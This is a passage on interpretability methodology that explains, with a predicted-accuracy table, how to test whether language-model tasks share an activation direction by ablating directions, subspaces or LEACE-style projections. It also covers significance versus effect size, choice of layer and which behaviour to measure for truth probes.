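The equal-noise model predicts the effect of removing a direction, here for seven tasks and *D* = 3. Suppose the language model decides each task by comparing the activation's projection on some direction with a threshold at the midpoint. If the removed direction has a cosine *r* with the direction the language model uses, the separation falls from *D* to *D*√(1 − *r*²). The table gives the language model's accuracy on a task after each removal.

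| Direction removed | Separate, perpendicular directions | Directions with a cosine of 0.5 | One shared direction | Model uses none of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a random one | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| General | 92% | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| Another task's | 93% | 90% | 50% | 93% |
| The task's own | 50% | 50% | 50% | 93% |

The size of the accuracy loss matters as well as its statistical significance. Removing the general direction slightly lowers accuracy on every task even when the model uses seven unrelated directions, because the general direction contains a small part of each. With enough test examples, that loss would be significantly larger than the loss from removing random directions, and a researcher who checked only for significance would wrongly conclude that the tasks share a direction.

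Real activations probably encode the same information in several directions, so the researcher should remove a subspace rather than one direction, then train a new probe to check that the information is gone. The random subspaces used for comparison should have the same number of dimensions and account for a similar share of the activations' variance. In Jiang's experiments, removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer seriously harmed performance on one task. Methods such as LEACE, which remove less, make the comparison easier to interpret.

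Researchers should not choose the layer by probe accuracy alone. In a version of Pythia-160M that Jiang trained to track nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

The right behaviour to measure depends on the property. For the truth of supplied statements, it could be the model's judgement of whether each is true. For the correctness of the model's own answers, accuracy is a poor choice if the probe reads the end of the answer, because removing a signal there can't change words the model has already written. A better test would be whether, without the signal, the model still revises its wrong answers or expresses less confidence in them.
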